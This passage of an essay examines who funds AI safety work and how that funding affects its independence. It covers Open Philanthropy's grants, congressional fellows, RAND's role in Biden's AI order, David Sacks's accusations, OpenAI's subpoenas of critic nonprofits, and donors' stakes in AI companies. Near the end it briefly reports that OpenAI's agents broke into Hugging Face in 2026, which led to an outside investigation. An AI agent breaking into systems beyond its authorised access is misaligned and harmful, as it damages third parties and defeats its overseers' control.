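Most young sciences also begin with a small group of people who train and cite one another, so this pattern does not prove that the field's claims are wrong. It matters more how often outsiders can check them. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat an experiment on a language model, whereas a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive rests largely on judgement. Karnofsky's early forecast relied on long conversations with close friends, and he could not share everything behind it. The AI Impacts surveys were better evidence because they drew on researchers outside the community, even though a grant helped to pay for them.

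Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about universities. By building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. In academia, for example, a journal editor can send a paper to reviewers who have no connection with the author's funder.

Some of the money now also goes to journalism. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, had promised to spend that sum on AI coverage by the end of 2027. The newsrooms that take the money may remain independent, but unless they disclose the funding, readers cannot know that a story and the experts it quotes may have related funders.

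### What the donors disclosed

The charge of secrecy became prominent in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

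Lazzaro called this influence covert, but also explained that a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Lazzaro compared it with corporate lobbying. Five of the largest technology companies, including Amazon and Google, spent a total of almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is more than Grilo's trend line gives for all of Open Philanthropy's AI risk awards in 2021, though the companies lobbied on many subjects besides AI.

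Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funds. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a supporter's account, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that fellows are on loan from industry, but it does not answer the objection that a donor is helping to choose who advises senators.

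The funding was public. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, to complain that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 and that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The letter's footnotes (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cite Open Philanthropy's own grant pages and Horizon's public list of fellows. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the largest of these gifts, $10.5 million in October 2023, lists four uses that Matheny chose for it, and names Luke Muehlhauser as the person who recommended it.

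A donor trying to hide its influence would not publish a grants database like Open Philanthropy's, and many charities publish much less. But the database has gaps that matter for judging influence. Open Philanthropy often published grants late, so a reader in October 2023, when Biden signed his executive order on AI, probably could not have looked up that month's gift to RAND. The entry for a grant to an intermediary such as Horizon does not show which senator's office ends up with a fellow. Some grants are private, although 80,000 Hours thought they were only a small part of the total.

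The database also helps only people who already suspect a connection, since someone reading a policy paper or meeting a Senate aide would otherwise have no reason to search it. The remedy is simple. 80,000 Hours, for example, disclosed its own main funder at the top of its guide to grantmaking.

The preference for quiet work made suspicion more likely. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including the controls on chip exports, to dozens of people who had worked for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". He wanted to correct colleagues who overrated public argument, and he may well have been right about what works, but Politico's readers were objecting to this way of making policy.

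### Shares in companies that regulation might help

The Senate letter also lists personal ties. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz argued that the executive order protected established AI companies and that RAND's connections explained its role in the order.

These ties are real, but Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from a Facebook fortune, and it gave the OpenAI grant rather than receiving it. RAND also played down its role in the order, describing its contribution as initial recommendations, while Politico reported that it had provided substantial written drafts. Cruz noted that all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress appeared in the order. That suggests RAND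 influenced the order, although officials may have heard the same advice from others.

The Washington Examiner made a similar case about CSET. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny entered the White House. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan helped design the chip restrictions that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

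Open Philanthropy made its main grant to CSET in January 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the idea that Moskovitz funded CSET to help Anthropic. But from 2021 he had a financial interest in Anthropic, which CSET's policy work could help, while his foundation remained CSET's largest donor. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

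The critics also disagree about which side the donors were on. Politico's sources feared that talk of distant catastrophes would divert Congress from rules that would bind companies now. Sacks and other allies of the industry complain that the same donors want far too much regulation. Both could be right if the rules were cheap for large companies and ruinous for small ones. Critics would need to show this for a particular rule, and a list of who knows whom is not enough to show it.

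Some people inside effective altruism had a related worry. In the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, as saying that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so could reduce their influence. If so, closeness to companies made donors more cautious about regulation, the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

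### The charge that donors manufactured the fear

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology and had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China and 39 per cent in the United States thought AI did more good than harm.

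The poll compares two countries that differ in their news media, politics and recent economic growth, so it cannot isolate the effect of donations. Changes within one country over time are a better test. In YouGov's British polls, the share of adults who put AI among the most likely causes of human extinction barely changed between 2016 and early 2022, while Open Philanthropy awarded well over $100 million for work on AI risk. The share more than doubled by June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Donors had also mostly avoided publicity until then.

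Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

Weiss-Blatt's own evidence points to another cause, reader demand, which gave editors enough reason to run frightening stories without any donor's help. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she reported that a *Guardian* piece on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Journalists told her that people pay more attention to threats and have grown up with films about machines taking over.

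She had a stronger case when she said that a few donors funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and that reporters seldom mentioned it. She asked reporters to find out who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. That is a fair request, and reporters should ask the same questions about people who call the warnings exaggerated, because many of those critics work for or invest in AI companies.

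The accusation has since spread to individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that reached more than a hundred million people within a day. In a critical account, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) described Coxon as a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement whose allies had helped to publicise the resignation, but thought the fear was sincere. A month later, in the Stanford student paper article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged that the movement had planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown, using political action committees, charities and advocacy groups.

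By 2026 there was an organised campaign for regulation, and the donors' money had become large enough to matter to it. But campaigners on most issues plan together, and this does not make their concern false.

### OpenAI asks who pays its critics

In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a nonprofit that had criticised the company's restructuring, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said OpenAI asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Elon Musk, whom the company was fighting in court. He said it also asked him for private messages about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies.

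Calvin accepted that the questions about Musk might have been in good faith, but said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He considered the demand for messages about the bill an attempt at intimidation. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI, including Encode, received subpoenas. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the subpoena to another of them, The Midas Project, demanded its communications with journalists.

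Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that it had not opposed the bill. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Kwon considered the subpoenas routine.

A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying its critics. But finding out whether Musk funded a group does not require its private messages about a bill, and even a weak subpoena may be expensive for a small nonprofit to answer. People already knew that a few billionaires paid for much of the AI safety field, which probably made OpenAI's suspicion easier to believe, so groups with no connection to Musk had to prove it.

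Neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt offered evidence that people trust a warning less once they know who funded it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same article about AI risk, naming the donor to half of them, and asking how much they trusted it. To reliably detect a fall from 50 to 45 per cent in the share who trust the article, they would need about 1,600 people in each group. A third group could read that an AI company had paid, which would show whether readers distrust only these donors or any wealthy funder. The loss of legitimacy is clear among politicians and journalists, but it is unknown among the public without such a study.

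### Safety money from AI fortunes

During the attention trough, very little that a grantee discovered about AI could affect the donors' wealth, which came mostly from Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency. That has changed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a forecast by Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, that new AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The forecast came from a model and assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

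According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has since pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. If 5 per cent of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, it would provide $2 billion a year, more than the $1.8 billion that the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecast from all donors in 2026.

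A donor who holds shares in an AI company can lose money because of a grantee's work. For example, a founder might promise a foundation $10 billion in shares, and a group the foundation funds might persuade the government to delay the company's next model. If the share price then fell by a tenth, the foundation would have $1 billion less to give. The founder may gladly accept that loss, since many such founders say they want stricter rules. But if the foundation later drops the group, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because of the group's findings or for some ordinary reason.

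The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A safety group it funds would be criticising its donor's directors whenever it criticised OpenAI. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), which is critical of the movement, warns that AI company staff could soon direct well over $100 billion and would probably use it to pursue their own political aims.

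The new money could also disappear quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asked a few informed people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One of them passed on a 10 per cent estimate from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to such a fall. If half of a donor's income came from AI shares, the fall would cut its budget by 40 per cent, and other safety donors would be cutting theirs at the same time.

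One respondent thought this might be acceptable because safety funding would be much less useful if AI had stalled. That depends on why the shares fell. If a government shut down one company and favoured another, as Chen imagined, the danger might be as great as before and safety groups would have less money to study it.

Redwood Research's funding ties show how hard it has become to call any group independent. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient had once funded OpenAI, and its main backer, Moskovitz, was an early investor in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

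Critics of harsh findings could say that a rival's investor had paid for them, and critics of mild ones could say that OpenAI had chosen its own investigators. Neither complaint would prove that Redwood was wrong. An advantage of the grant is that a group with $36 million from elsewhere doesn't need OpenAI's next contract, as a commercial auditor might. Stan feared that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how much those companies were worth. That describes the money now arriving better than it describes the grants that built Redwood, which began in 2021 with a donor whose wealth came mainly from Facebook.

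Redwood's independence therefore depends less on its donor than on the terms of the investigation, such as which records it could examine and whether it could publish without OpenAI's approval. If the second group had different funders, worked separately and reached the same conclusions, readers who distrust Moskovitz would still have a reason to believe those conclusions.
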